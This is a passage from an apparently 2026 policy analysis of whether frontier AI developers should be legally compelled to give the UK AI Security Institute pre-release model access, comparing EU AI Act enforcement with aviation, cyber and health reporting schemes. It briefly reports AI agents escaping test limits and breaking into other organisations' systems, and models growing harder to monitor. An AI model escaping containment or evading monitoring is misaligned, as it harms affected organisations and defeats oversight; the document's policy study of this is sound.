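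Testers also need more time than they once did because safeguards have improved. The time the institute's red team takes to find a universal jailbreak (a general method of getting around a model's safety rules) rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models, an increase of about 40 times, according to DSIT's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, a December 2025 release from the technology department. A company that still offers the same few days of access is in practice allowing less testing than before.

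How much testers can learn also depends on which version of a model they can use. ITPro describes Mythos 5.1 as having relaxed safeguards, so testers would probably have learned more from it than from Fable 5.1. Anthropic launched Fable 5.1 on the same day for wider use, and the institute could try it like any other customer.

Even with complete access to a finished model, an institute would not see everything that happens inside the company. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. An institute examining its own copy of the model might never see such behaviour, because the behaviour depends partly on how the company has set up its tests. In September Dame Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science committee, wrote to Narayan to ask what reporting requirements covered such incidents, whether voluntary commitments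 were still sufficient, and what confidence the government had in the companies' own tests before release (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). How much companies tell the institute about training their models remains disputed.

The public learns only part of what the testers find. The institute's May 2024 results gave the five models code names, so readers could not tell which company had made each one. In January 2026 Narayan said that the institute aimed to publish results "where possible", given commercial and security sensitivities. Its report on Mythos Preview shows that the institute can name a model and publish quickly, but a company that objects on commercial grounds also controls access to its next model.

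### How far goodwill has gone

Voluntary access has worked better than reports from early 2024 suggested it would. Anthropic considered one of its models too dangerous to release but gave it to UK AISI, and OpenAI shared its most powerful model with the institute before launch. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, says UK AISI has more overall capacity than its American counterpart, according to TNW. A company that wants a serious test therefore has a practical reason to cooperate, apart from any promise it has made.

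The promises are still vague. In the February 2025 government release announcing the institute's new name, Anthropic said it would "continue to work closely" with UK AISI (DSIT, 2025). Anthropic did not clearly break that promise by withholding Mythos 5.1, since the promise specified no model or date. De Zoete could truthfully say the institute was in daily conversation with Anthropic even while it could not test the company's newest model.

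The events of 2026 also showed that British testers' access can depend on the US government, whatever AI companies think of the testers. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute thinks the US increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. He called the refusal of access to Mythos 5.1 "just the start of what is to come", and said that a British strategy relying on UK AISI for more than another two years was "unserious". The return of access in October counts against the strongest version of his prediction, but it came through lobbying and meetings between ministers and executives, and a new dispute with Washington could undo it. Ed Newton-Rex, who campaigns on AI and creators' rights, concluded that governments should make testing mandatory. However, a British law might not have overcome an American objection.

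How often companies refuse is unknown, because neither they nor the institute has to disclose refusals. Ministers generally decline to say which models the institute has received, but officials have made exceptions when the news was good. The Cabinet Office pointed to the testing of GPT-6 Astra when journalists asked about Mythos 5.1, and Narayan named Gemini 4 Argon in his speech. The public record therefore probably makes access look more regular than it is.

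The total of more than 30 models tested also doesn't show how many models companies refused to provide. Suppose the institute tested exactly 30 models, all before release. It would have received 86% of the models it wanted if companies had refused it five others, but only half if they had refused it another 30.

Parliament has not filled the gap. The public learned that access to Mythos 5.1 had been refused from officials who spoke to a newspaper and from a director's letter to a committee chair. That committee had struggled to arrange a meeting with the institute. On 7 September, Byrne (2026), in *Business and Trade Committee meeting*, complained that the institute had not confirmed a July request until that week, and had then proposed a date when MPs would be away.

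The government could publish when UK AISI received each major model and when the model launched, without revealing test results. The list would also show which companies had refused or delivered late, and the institute would still have to ask those companies for their next models.

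## Whether legal powers would make access easier

Unlike a voluntary agreement, a law could require a company to hand over a model and punish it for refusing. But most frontier developers are American, and the US government seems to have caused at least some of the refusals that UK AISI faced in 2026. The EU has been able to demand access since August 2026. By the end of November it had sent companies several rounds of questions, but there was no public sign that it had used its powers to obtain a model.

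### What the law would have to specify

Compelled access means access that a company must give by law, with a penalty for refusal. Parliament would have to decide whether developers must submit every frontier model a fixed number of days before release, or only the models a public body asks to see. The EU relies on requests. Pisonero Hernández reports that Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said information requests and, "where necessary, access to models" would become mandatory from August.

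Letting the authority request the models it wants to test spares companies pointless tests, but it has to know about a model in time to ask for it. Article 52 of the AI Act helps by requiring companies to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the threshold for systemic risk. Without a similar duty in British law, UK AISI might first hear of a model on the day it went on sale.

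It is harder to settle which models the law should cover. The AI Act mainly concerns models that companies place on the EU market. That became a problem after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face and Anthropic's models got into the systems of three other organisations, all during tests. Lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers testing (Constantin, 2026, *AI must remain under human direction*). A Commission official replied that the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but that they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. According to Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*, which quotes the official, this reading could lead to the first court battles over the Act.

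If the official is right, the Commission gains power over an unreleased model only after the company has lost control of it, which is too late for testing to prevent the escape. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, reads the Act more broadly and warns companies not to assume that it exempts models they keep in-house. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that Virkkunen also says the rules cover a model's whole life cycle.

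A British law could avoid this dispute by explicitly covering unreleased models, including those a company uses only internally. A company may use its strongest model to write code or run experiments for months before selling it, so excluding such models would leave a large gap. But a duty covering them would be hard to enforce, because a regulator can't threaten to take a product off the market if the company isn't selling it.

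The law would also have to specify what the company must hand over. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) compares six types of access, from sending a model questions to inspecting its internals, its training data and the computers that run it. The paper draws on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and matches each type to risks such as theft of the model, stolen passwords and access that continues after the test has ended. Google supported the paper. It covers private evaluators and not government regulators, but a government tester could also leak a model.

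A company that is told to hand over the weights of a model skilled at hacking therefore has a legitimate reason to hesitate, and a court might struggle to tell whether the company is using it as an excuse. When a journalist asked the Commission in May 2026 how it would protect a model it received, its spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, gave no specifics, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*. A statute could remove much of the excuse by putting duties on the testers as well. Hurel and colleagues recommend giving evaluators only the access they need, and only for a limited time.

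A company that refuses access can face the AI Act's maximum fine, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, but the fine would come long after the launch. To get a model tested before release, a law would need to block its release until the testers had received it. That comes close to licensing, and some governments that want access may not want to go that far.

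### What a court could not order

A court can check whether a company delivered a document on time, but not whether its engineers were frank. Similarly, a law could make the company provide an engineer for ten hours, but the company could send one who had joined the week before.

The same applies to the version of the model that testers receive. If a law required a model "without safeguards", the company could switch off its filters but keep the training that makes the model refuse dangerous requests. It could also supply the model without the software tools that let it browse files and run programs, or with a limit that cuts off each attempt after a few minutes. The model would then do badly at the 32-step network attack, and the testers might conclude that it lacked the skill. Preparing a good test version takes work by people who know the model and want the test to succeed.

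Precise drafting can close some of these gaps. The Commission's July regulation on model evaluations, in force since 10 August, allows testers to ask for whatever access the company's own employees have, which gives a court a definite standard. But this doesn't help if the company has never built the version the testers need. The Commission would then have to show that it could order the company to make something new.

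Powers to question staff might also be narrower than they appear. Mondaq lists interviews and inspections of premises among the AI Office's powers over AI systems, such as a chatbot that a company builds on its own model. For the models themselves, it lists requests for information, evaluations and corrective measures. A frontier developer usually makes both models and systems, so investigators may still be able to inspect its premises, but the company could dispute questions that went beyond the system.

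All this limits what a law could add, but a voluntary agreement can't guarantee a good test version either. Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026) reports that when the EU's cyber security agency, ENISA, tried to obtain the model in 2026, Anthropic agreed in principle, but the two then argued for months about the type and scope of access. A law that set default terms, such as the version, the number of days and the security arrangements, could have shortened the argument even with a willing company.

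### How the EU has used its powers

In April 2026, UK AISI was testing Mythos Preview while the EU had no access to the model. The EU's AI Office could not enforce the AI Act's rules on models until 2 August, so in April it relied on companies' voluntary cooperation, as UK AISI did. It also had less experience of testing and a shorter relationship with the companies. The EU's lack of access therefore does not show that companies avoid regulators or that the AI Act was useless.

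The Commission's access to models that spring depended on which companies were willing to help. OpenAI approached the Commission and offered access to GPT-5.5 Cyber. Anthropic had held four or five meetings with the Commission about Mythos, but Regnier said these had not reached a stage where he could speculate about access. The Decoder reported that he avoided a question about whether the Commission had requested the model.

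Companies were already telling the Commission about incidents before it could fine them. In July, officials said that OpenAI and Anthropic had told them privately about their agents' break-ins before the news became public (The Indian Express, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*). But Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU had learned of OpenAI's incident from a company blog post (高, 2026, *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*). The officials were better placed to know what the companies had told them, though they also had a reason to defend themselves. Either way, both companies were still talking to the Commission days before enforcement was due to begin.

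The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August, probably on the 24th, the date Mätzler gives. Mondaq dates them to the 29th, but Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported them on the 26th. One set asked developers of advanced models about safety and security. The other went to more than 30 companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in informal talks about compliance. Arab48 says the replies from all 30 were about safety and security, which seems to merge the two sets.

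The safety questions covered how developers protect their models from theft by people or other AI systems, and how they monitor use after release. The Commission also asked what access developers give outside evaluators and what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests*. The answers could show whether companies treat private testers better than public ones.

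There is some doubt about whether the requests were legally binding. Mondaq says they were, and that a company can be fined for ignoring one. Mätzler, whose firm represents AI providers, reports that the Office titled them "Simple request for information". For AI systems, as opposed to models, Mondaq says a company may ignore a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply. The Act has no such exemption for requests about models, so these were probably binding despite the title.

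By October the AI Office had sent requests to OpenAI and Anthropic about the summer's break-ins, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). Constantin reports that in the same investigation, both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, and the Office had judged them insufficient. This is the best evidence so far that legal powers add something to voluntary cooperation. UK AISI can only ask again if it finds a company's documents insufficient.

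However, the Commission has also mostly just asked again. In November it asked both companies for more information, including how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models were becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026). Three civil society groups, joined by two members of the European Parliament and several researchers, wrote an open letter urging EU leaders to move on to evaluations, removal from the market and fines. They objected that the Act's most demanding duties rest on companies' own declarations, which the EU has little capacity to check.

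### Did the EU get Mythos?

ENISA was testing Mythos 5 by 10 September, three months after Anthropic released it to selected partners, according to Euronews' *The EU got access to Anthropic's most powerful model, months later* (2026). BDM's *Après cinq mois de négociations, l’UE accède enfin à Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the agency was also testing OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. ENISA did not get Mythos 5.1, which Anthropic had also withheld from UK AISI.

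None of these reports mentions the AI Office receiving either model. ENISA supports the Commission department that includes the AI Office, so the Office may have learned some of the results. But ENISA has no power to enforce the AI Act, and Regnier attributed its access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic.

In late May, before the AI Office's powers applied, Anthropic proposed giving ENISA access to Mythos 5. The White House then restricted foreign access to the model, which complicated the talks, and later eased the restrictions. ENISA got the model five weeks after the AI Office's powers took effect. Perhaps Anthropic preferred to settle with ENISA before the AI Office sent a demand, but Bloomberg's account is at least as consistent with an ordinary negotiation that the White House interrupted.

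Mythos 5.1 would have been a better test of the law. Anthropic had told UK AISI that no organisation outside the US had the model. If that was true, Anthropic had arguably not placed it on the EU market, so the Commission might have struggled to demand access, and the dispute over unreleased models would have come up immediately. A company can so avoid a duty tied to the market by keeping its most dangerous model out of that market, though the model may still affect people there.

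### American companies and American orders

A British access law would have the same weakness. Parliament can pass a law that applies to foreign companies, as the EU has done for providers that supply its market, but enforcing it abroad would be difficult. American courts do not usually enforce another country's fines, so a British regulator would in practice have to act against a company's sales, assets and staff in Britain.

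Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. A regulator could deliver an order to those offices and question the staff. But an order to a London subsidiary is useful only if the subsidiary controls what the regulator wants. If an American parent company keeps a model's weights on American servers, the London staff may be unable to hand them over without the parent's permission.

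The market gives Britain some leverage, though less than the EU has. Suppose a company has worldwide sales of £40 billion a year, with 20% in the EU and 4% in Britain. A fine of 3% of worldwide turnover would be £1.2 billion, which is 15% of the company's EU sales but 75% of its British sales. The company could therefore find it cheaper to leave Britain than to comply. Raising the fine would not help, because a company that has left has little reason to pay it.

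Leaving Britain would have drawbacks that the sales figures don't capture. The company would lose its British customers to rivals, and other governments might copy the law anyway. Most companies would probably comply with a modest demand, such as two weeks' access under secure conditions, but Britain would have less chance of obtaining the weights of an unreleased model.

The US government has much more leverage over the same companies because their headquarters, most of their senior staff and much of their computing are in the US. When the commerce secretary ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals, the company suspended Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for everyone. Four days later, one peer told the House of Lords that Anthropic had received less than 90 minutes' notice. Another defended the order as a response to security flaws, made under existing US legislation. The exchange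 did not establish how much notice Anthropic received.

The American order stopped access, which is easier than obtaining a good test. The US government has also relied on informal requests when it wants to see models first. Companies take those requests seriously because they know an order could follow, but Britain has no comparable leverage over American developers.

If the US government forbids a company to share a model and British law requires it to, the company has to break one country's law. It would almost certainly obey the US, where its executives could face prosecution. British law could exempt companies whose own government forbids sharing, but the US government could then cancel the duty at any time. Without the exemption, the company might withdraw from Britain, in which case UK AISI still couldn't test the model and British customers would lose access to the product.

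A company that has only promised to share a model with UK AISI has little basis for refusing an informal White House request to withhold it. If British law required the company to share the model, it could say so, and American officials would have to drop the request or issue a formal order. They might well issue the order, but it would need a legal basis and a signature, and it would annoy an ally more openly than a phone call.

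### The refusals of 2026 under a British statute

The table shows how this reasoning applies to the 2026 cases under a hypothetical statute that requires access before release and covers models that the company does not sell in Britain.

| Case | Apparent cause | Likely effect of a statute |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5, suspended in June | A formal US order | Little or none while the order lasted |
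| Mythos 5.1, withheld in September | Unknown, perhaps a US request | Possibly decisive if Anthropic had a free choice, and uncertain if Washington had asked |
| Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, September | A reported US request, which the companies may not have followed | A legal reason to share the models on time, unless the US issued an order |

The statute would have helped least in June, the only case with a documented order. It might have helped most with Mythos 5.1, but that depends on Anthropic's reasons, which the company has never given. A statute limited to models on the British market would probably not have covered Mythos 5.1.

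An earlier dispute better supports the argument for a law. Google reportedly gave UK AISI Gemini 2.5 Pro only after releasing it in March 2025, and no report blamed the US government for the delay. Google also has a large AI laboratory in London and much British business to lose, so a legal duty to share the model before release would very likely have worked.

A law that guaranteed only access would not have satisfied every critic either. In the June debate, a peer called for UK AISI to have a statutory power to delay or prevent launches. UK AISI already had access to both Mythos and Fable before release, so the peer was complaining about what happened after the tests.

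### Reserve powers, public refusals and contracts

Parliament could keep access voluntary but create a power to compel it if a company refuses. UK AISI would ask for a model as it does now. If the company said no, a minister or regulator, rather than the institute, could order it to provide the model within a few days and forbid the model's release in Britain until it complied.

The AI Office has been working in roughly this way, accepting voluntary documents from OpenAI and Anthropic before turning to its powers. The British version would need to be quicker, because a company could stall in talks as its launch date approached.

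A reserve power also depends on a clear definition of refusal. A company might send the model two days before launch, or send it with the filters still on, and still claim to have cooperated. If the law counted only outright refusals, companies would learn to provide only minimal access. A broad definition would bring back much of the pressure of an ordinary legal duty, since any disagreement about a test could end in an order.

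A duty to report refusals would be less intrusive. The government could already publish a list of the models it receives, but a law could require companies to report instead. When a company launched a frontier model, it would have to state when UK AISI had asked for the model, when the institute had received it, and which version the company had supplied. Reporting at launch would avoid revealing unreleased models, but it would leave out those the company kept for internal use.

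Publicity may not be enough to change a company's mind. The press widely covered the refusal to give UK AISI access to Mythos 5.1, but nothing public shows that the institute then received the model. If the US government had asked for the refusal, the company might be unwilling or unable to say so, and its published reason would mislead people. Still, a duty to publish the reason would be a small burden and would fill a gap in the public record.

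A government department could also use public contracts to secure access, by agreeing to buy an AI service only if the supplier had given UK AISI access to the underlying model before release. The contract could require things that are awkward to put in a statute, such as a prepared test version and a set number of hours with named engineers. A supplier that sent an uninformed engineer could lose the renewal, even though no court would have fined it.

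The condition would be strongest where several companies could do the same job. In the Lords debate, a peer worried that the government's growing dependence on US companies in health, education and security was creating a "critical vulnerability". A department that can't manage without a supplier can't easily threaten to end its contract. A company that sells little to the British government could ignore the condition, and so could one that is holding its best model back from sale.

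### Evidence that would settle the question

The EU and Britain now offer a fairly good comparison, since the same companies deal with a body with legal powers in Brussels and one without them in London. For each major model, researchers would need to know when the AI Office and UK AISI received it, which version each got and how long each had before release. If the AI Office regularly received models at least as early as UK AISI, despite its smaller staff and shorter history, its legal powers would probably be part of the reason.

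A few individual cases would be more useful than the averages. The best would be one in which a company refused to give the AI Office a model, then handed it over after a formal demand, with no change in American policy in between. If the company instead paid a fine or kept the model out of Europe, that would be strong evidence against compelled access. The Commission could also demand a model that no European customer can buy, and the courts could rule on whether the Act covers it.

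Researchers would also have to look at what information companies volunteer. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission about their incidents in July, before it could fine them. If later briefings came only after formal requests, and lawyers wrote them, the EU might be learning less about models even though it was getting access to them more easily. The AI Office and UK AISI could track this by recording how often companies told them about problems without being asked.

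## Whether ties to a regulator make companies less open: evidence from other fields

American aviation has counted voluntary safety reports since the 1970s, under a regulator that punishes pilots who break its rules. These records are the closest thing to an experiment on whether people tell experts less when an enforcer might find out. Cyber security and health care have rules meant to address the same concern, but there is much less evidence on whether those rules work.

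### Who received the pilots' reports

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles airport near Washington flew into a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain, according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026). That airline warned its own pilots but had no system for warning other airlines' pilots.

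In spring 1975, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which sets and enforces American aviation rules, invited pilots and controllers to report hazards. *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (1975), the FAA circular that explained the scheme, acknowledged that many incidents might go unreported because people feared enforcement. The agency therefore promised to discipline nobody for a violation that someone involved reported within five days, except in cases such as crimes, accidents and gross negligence. It would also keep names confidential on written request, as far as the law allowed.

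Few people took up the offer. Many in aviation distrusted the FAA, partly because they believed it had manipulated or left out data from an earlier study of near collisions. The pilots' union told the FAA that someone else had to receive the reports, according to AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots. The FAA then asked NASA, which had no power to punish pilots, to run the scheme. It began in April 1976 and received 1,464 reports in its first three months, according to NASA's early account, *NASA aviation safety reporting system*.

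*The Aviation Safety Reporting System* (Eisenbraun, 1980), a law review history, puts the increase in reports at about tenfold. AOPA says that the FAA's version had received no reports after six months, which is hard to reconcile with a tenfold rise unless some arrived later. The tenfold figure comes from congressional testimony by aviation groups that wanted to keep the scheme unchanged, so its exact size deserves little weight. But in both accounts, the FAA received very few reports and NASA soon received many.

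The FAA had offered immunity before NASA was involved, so immunity alone can't explain the increase. The switch from the FAA to NASA as recipient may not explain all of it either. NASA routinely removed names from reports, and the main aviation organisations, which had opposed the FAA's version, now urged their members to take part. AOPA also says that a senior FAA official insisted on making the immunity stronger. These changes came at about the same time, so the figures can't separate their effects.

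NASA's procedure makes it difficult to trace a report to its author. An analyst may telephone the person who sent it, but then returns the strip of the form with their name and deletes the names of other people and companies. NASA forwards reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with the names attached. The FAA has promised not to ask for the other reports. Under its regulations, it cannot use them, or information derived from them, to punish anyone. It can still act on a violation that it learns about from another source, according to the FAA's current circular, *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021).

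Eisenbraun gives an example of what such a system can uncover. A pilot approaching Las Vegas on a moonless night descended to 3,500 feet and followed a controller's directions, then learned that the minimum safe altitude there was 4,800 feet. He was responsible for keeping clear of the ground, so he had a reason to keep quiet, but he reported the incident anyway. It was the second report of its kind, and the FAA changed the local procedures after NASA alerted it.

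### What happened when immunity shrank

The FAA had also run a scheme for reporting near collisions from 1968 to 1971. According to testimony Eisenbraun cites, it withdrew the immunity after about a year and then received so few reports that it abandoned the scheme. This is a more direct test of immunity than the move to NASA, because the FAA received the reports throughout. But the evidence again comes from groups with an interest in the answer, and Eisenbraun doesn't give the number of reports.

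In March 1979 the head of the FAA, Langhorne Bond, tried to end the immunity pilots had under NASA's reporting scheme. He wanted to keep the reports anonymous but let the FAA punish violations it had discovered independently. His main evidence was that the agency had completed 324 enforcement actions against airline pilots in 1976 and 1977, and that immunity had prevented another 116. If those figures are right, immunity blocked about a quarter of the cases the FAA could have brought. Congressman John Burton, whose subcommittee oversaw the agency, replied that 28% of the blocked actions had failed because the FAA had not asked NASA within the 45-day limit whether anyone had filed a report.

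The two sides compromised. Since July 1979, immunity has covered only people who file a report themselves and have no recent violation on record, which now means none in the past five years. They must also prove that they filed within ten days. The FAA can still find that they broke a rule, but it does not fine them or suspend their licence if the violation was inadvertent.

Reports kept coming in after immunity was weakened, although aviation groups had warned that they would dry up. *The US Aviation Safety Reporting System* (1997) describes growth from about 3,000 reports a year to 32,000, and NASA counted 106,087 in 2023. This growth proves little about the effect of immunity, because air traffic also grew, people can now file online, and airlines can send NASA copies of reports from their own systems. But it does suggest that a reporting scheme can survive alongside a fairly active enforcer.

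William Reynard, who directed the scheme at NASA, distinguished two kinds of protection. One stops the regulator from using a report against the person who made it. The other waives the penalty even if the regulator finds out some other way. In *The Acquisition and Use of Incident Data*, he thought that a scheme might succeed without the waiver but that the limit on use was "essential". Experience after 1979 partly supports him, since the FAA narrowed the waiver but kept the limit on use.

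The protection has drawbacks, however. Bond complained that many of the reports were nearly a year old when they reached the FAA and that his staff could not verify them. NASA's analysts may not check a report with other people, so the reports are frank but hard to use as proof. Bond's regional directors told him that the scheme had taught them nothing significant, though an advisory committee drawn largely from the aviation industry disagreed.

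### A separation made for other reasons

Congress also separated the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents, from the Department of Transportation. The board had been attached to the department since 1967. A 1974 law made it a fully independent agency from April 1975.

Congress separated the board from the Department of Transportation because accidents may reveal mistakes by the department, including the FAA, and Congress doubted that investigators could criticise a department they belonged to. NTSB's *History of The National Transportation Safety Board* gives objectivity as the reason and does not mention companies' candour. The law also requires the board and other federal agencies to exchange appropriate information from their investigations. The case therefore supports making testers independent of ministers and regulators, but it provides very little evidence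 about whether companies would tell them more.

### Confidential help after a cyber attack

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) is more like UK AISI. It is a state technical body with no regulatory powers, and it depends on companies to tell it things they would prefer to keep quiet. It helps organisations that have suffered serious cyber attacks. When an attack exposes personal data, the Information Commissioner's Office, the data protection regulator, can fine the organisation that was attacked.

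Freshfields' *Combating cyber crime trumps information sharing*, written after the data regulator gained stronger powers in 2018, warned that organisations might be reluctant to tell another government body about an attack if this invited the regulator's scrutiny. Slaughter and May's *ICO and NCSC sign joint MOU* says that the firm's clients sometimes raise the same worry and ask whether the NCSC will tell the regulator. This evidence is anecdotal, since it comes from law firms describing their own clients, but it concerns companies, whereas most of the aviation evidence is about individuals.

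At its annual conference in 2019, the NCSC promised not to pass on confidential information about an attack without the victim's consent. Hunton's *UK Government's National Cyber Security Centre Confirms It Will Not Share Confidential* describes this as an attempt to reassure organisations so that they would report attacks and ask for help. The NCSC and the Information Commissioner's Office put the promise in writing in September 2023.

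NCSC and ICO's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2023) sets stricter rules for information going from the NCSC to the regulator, the ICO, than for information going the other way. When the NCSC is helping an organisation after an attack, it needs consent to give the ICO information from that organisation. If the NCSC thinks the organisation may have a legal duty to report the attack, it will remind the organisation of its duties, but it won't judge whether the duty applies or make the report itself. The ICO can pass information about particular organisations to the NCSC where appropriate. The consent rule doesn't prevent the NCSC from helping to improve regulation, because it can still give the ICO general technical advice and threat assessments.

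The regulator has also agreed to publicise that it looks favourably on victims of nationally significant attacks who report to the NCSC and work with it, and to consider explaining more precisely how this might affect a fine. This gives companies a reason to talk to the NCSC even if they expect the regulator to find out about the attack anyway.

The agreement is not legally binding, but it cites a law that limits what GCHQ, the NCSC's parent intelligence agency, may disclose. According to the agreement, passing on a victim's information without consent might break that law. UK AISI has no comparable statute, so a minister who wanted companies to trust its promises of confidentiality might need to ask Parliament for one.

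Nobody seems to have measured whether the 2019 promise made companies more open. The NCSC and the data regulator still published a joint warning about unreported attacks afterwards, as Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC and ICO Dispel Incident Reporting Myths* describes. Companies may also hide attacks because they fear the reaction of customers, insurers or the press, so the warning doesn't prove that the promise failed. The government evidently thought the approach worth extending. In September 2024 the regulator signed a similar agreement with the National Crime Agency, which is itself an enforcement body, as Aleksiev reports.

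### Protected evidence in health care

England's health safety investigators have stronger legal protection for what people tell them. The Health Services Safety Investigations Body investigates why care failed and does not assign blame. The Health and Care Act 2022 generally forbids it to disclose what witnesses say or the other material it gathers, an arrangement known as a "safe space". A nurse who admits to giving the wrong dose can therefore expect her account not to go to her employer or her professional regulator.

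The safe space has exceptions. The chief investigator can disclose material if necessary to address a serious and continuing risk to patients or the public, but only to someone who can do something about the risk, and only as much as they need. Anyone else who wants the material has to apply to the High Court. The court must weigh the interests of justice against the harm disclosure could do to patient safety and to people's willingness to speak to investigators in future.

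The investigators can also require people to answer questions and hand over documents. Parliament evidently thought compulsion and candour were compatible, and combined a duty to answer with limits on what happens to the answers. The law could do the same for an AI institute by forcing a company to provide a model and barring the institute from passing an engineer's remarks to a regulator. But it is hard to know how much franker the protection makes health workers, since nobody can count what witnesses leave out.

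### Experts and enforcers in the same body

The US National Research Council, which advises the government on science, considered a similar question about cancer-causing chemicals. Its 1983 report *Risk Assessment in the Federal Government* recommended that agencies clearly distinguish assessing a risk from deciding what to do about it, but advised against requiring separate institutions for the two jobs, because the people who do them need to talk to each other. A regulator who sees only a final number may not understand how uncertain it is.

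The EU founded the European Food Safety Authority in 2002, after the crisis over mad cow disease had damaged public trust in official advice. The authority's scientists assess risks from food, while the European Commission and the member states decide what to allow. The EU separated these roles mainly to protect science from politics, not because it expected companies to be more open with a body that couldn't punish them.

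The food authority doesn't depend on companies' goodwill for much of its evidence. A company that wants approval for a new additive has to submit safety studies. The EU later became concerned that companies might leave out unfavourable results, and since 2021 has required them to notify the authority of the studies they commission to support an application. Separating the scientists from the decision-makers was evidently not enough to guarantee full disclosure.

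The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is the clearest counterexample to the claim that enforcement makes companies share less information. The agency assesses new drugs, decides whether companies may sell them, and acts against companies that break the rules. Companies still send it large amounts of data, including results that reflect badly on their products. Many also ask to meet its staff before starting a trial, because they want to learn about flaws in the design before spending years on the study.

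The FDA gets this cooperation largely because a company cannot sell a new drug without its approval. Even so, companies sometimes hide things from it. In 2012 GlaxoSmithKline pleaded guilty to failing to report safety data about its diabetes drug Avandia. The FDA is therefore good evidence that a licensing body can obtain documents and early consultation, but weaker evidence for the EU AI Office, which does not license ordinary releases.

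Aviation has a counterexample involving companies too. Under a separate FAA programme, airlines can avoid a penalty by disclosing their own violations directly to the FAA before the agency finds out. Southwest Airlines tried to do this after missing safety work on its Boeing 737s, but it did not qualify because whistleblowers inside the FAA had already raised the matter, according to AviationPros' *A Twist on Advisory Circular 00-58*. The FAA also gives limited immunity to pilots who report mistakes to programmes run by their own airlines, according to NASA's *ASRS*. An enforcer can evidently encourage some disclosure itself if it treats those who report their own violations more leniently than those it catches.

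These cases support a narrower claim than defenders of an advisory institute need. The history of the FAA's schemes is fairly persuasive evidence that people who could lose their licence are reluctant to confess to the body that would take it away. But the cases don't show that a regulator's mere existence makes people secretive. Reports to NASA grew even though the FAA could punish pilots throughout, and the data regulator can fine the organisations that the NCSC helps. In both fields, the rules about what information one body can pass to the other probably matter more than how separate the two bodies are.

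### Rules for passing findings to a regulator

The table compares these rules by applying them to the earlier hypothetical case of the engineer who tells UK AISI that a model's filter fails in Welsh. It assumes that Britain has a separate regulator for frontier models.

| Rule | Closest precedent | What would happen in the Welsh case |
|---|---|---|
| Consent | NCSC and the data regulator | UK AISI asks the company for permission to tell the regulator, and otherwise reminds it of any duty to report the flaw itself |
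| Limits on use | NASA's reporting scheme | The regulator cannot fine the company on the basis of what the engineer said |
| Exception for grave danger | Health safety investigators | UK AISI tells the regulator about the flaw if it creates a serious and continuing risk, but withholds the rest of the conversation |
| Separate re-testing | The FAA's use of other sources | The regulator tests the model itself and acts only on its own results |

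Consent works in cyber security partly because the victim often has a separate legal duty to tell the data regulator. A company with that duty breaks the law if it keeps quiet, even if the NCSC says nothing either. For a consent rule to be safe in AI, developers would need a similar duty to report serious flaws and incidents. Otherwise a company could tell UK AISI about a dangerous weakness, refuse consent to pass the information on, and release the model anyway.

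A limit on how a regulator uses the information it receives has to specify what counts as use. In its 1975 circular, the FAA waived discipline but reserved the right to correct a hazard. A British law could likewise let the regulator order a better filter without imposing a fine. This protection would help an AI company less than it helped pilots. When the FAA changed the procedures at Las Vegas, the pilot who had reported the problem lost nothing. If a regulator delayed a model's launch until the company repaired its filter, the company might lose far more than it would have paid in a fine.

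The exception for grave danger is also harder to apply to AI. NASA has to pass on reports of accidents, but the scheme loses little information as a result because the authorities usually know about a crash already. A dangerous ability in an unreleased model may be known only to the company and the institute, so the institute could lose a good deal of information through the exception. A narrow definition would help, such as one limited to flaws that give real assistance with mass-casualty weapons or major attacks on infrastructure. Someone other than the regulator should decide whether a finding meets the definition, as the chief investigator does in health care, because the regulator would have to see the finding to decide.

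Re-testing gives the company a fair hearing, since the regulator has to prove the flaw with evidence the company can examine. But if a regulator tests a model in Welsh only because UK AISI suggested doing so, the regulator is still using the engineer's disclosure. The FAA's ban on using "information derived" from a report would probably prohibit this. Without such a ban, re-testing offers little protection, because the hard part of finding a flaw is often knowing where to look.

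The regulator could get round this by choosing a wide set of tests in advance and running them on every model. If the set already included requests in Welsh, the regulator would have found the flaw without the engineer's help. UK AISI could use what it had learned from all the companies to add new languages and methods to the set, much as the NCSC gives the data regulator general technical advice. The flaw might go unpunished in the first model, but the regulator would be more likely to catch it in the next. The regulator would have to keep some of the tests secret, or companies would repair only the weaknesses they knew it would check.

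### Where the comparison with AI companies fails

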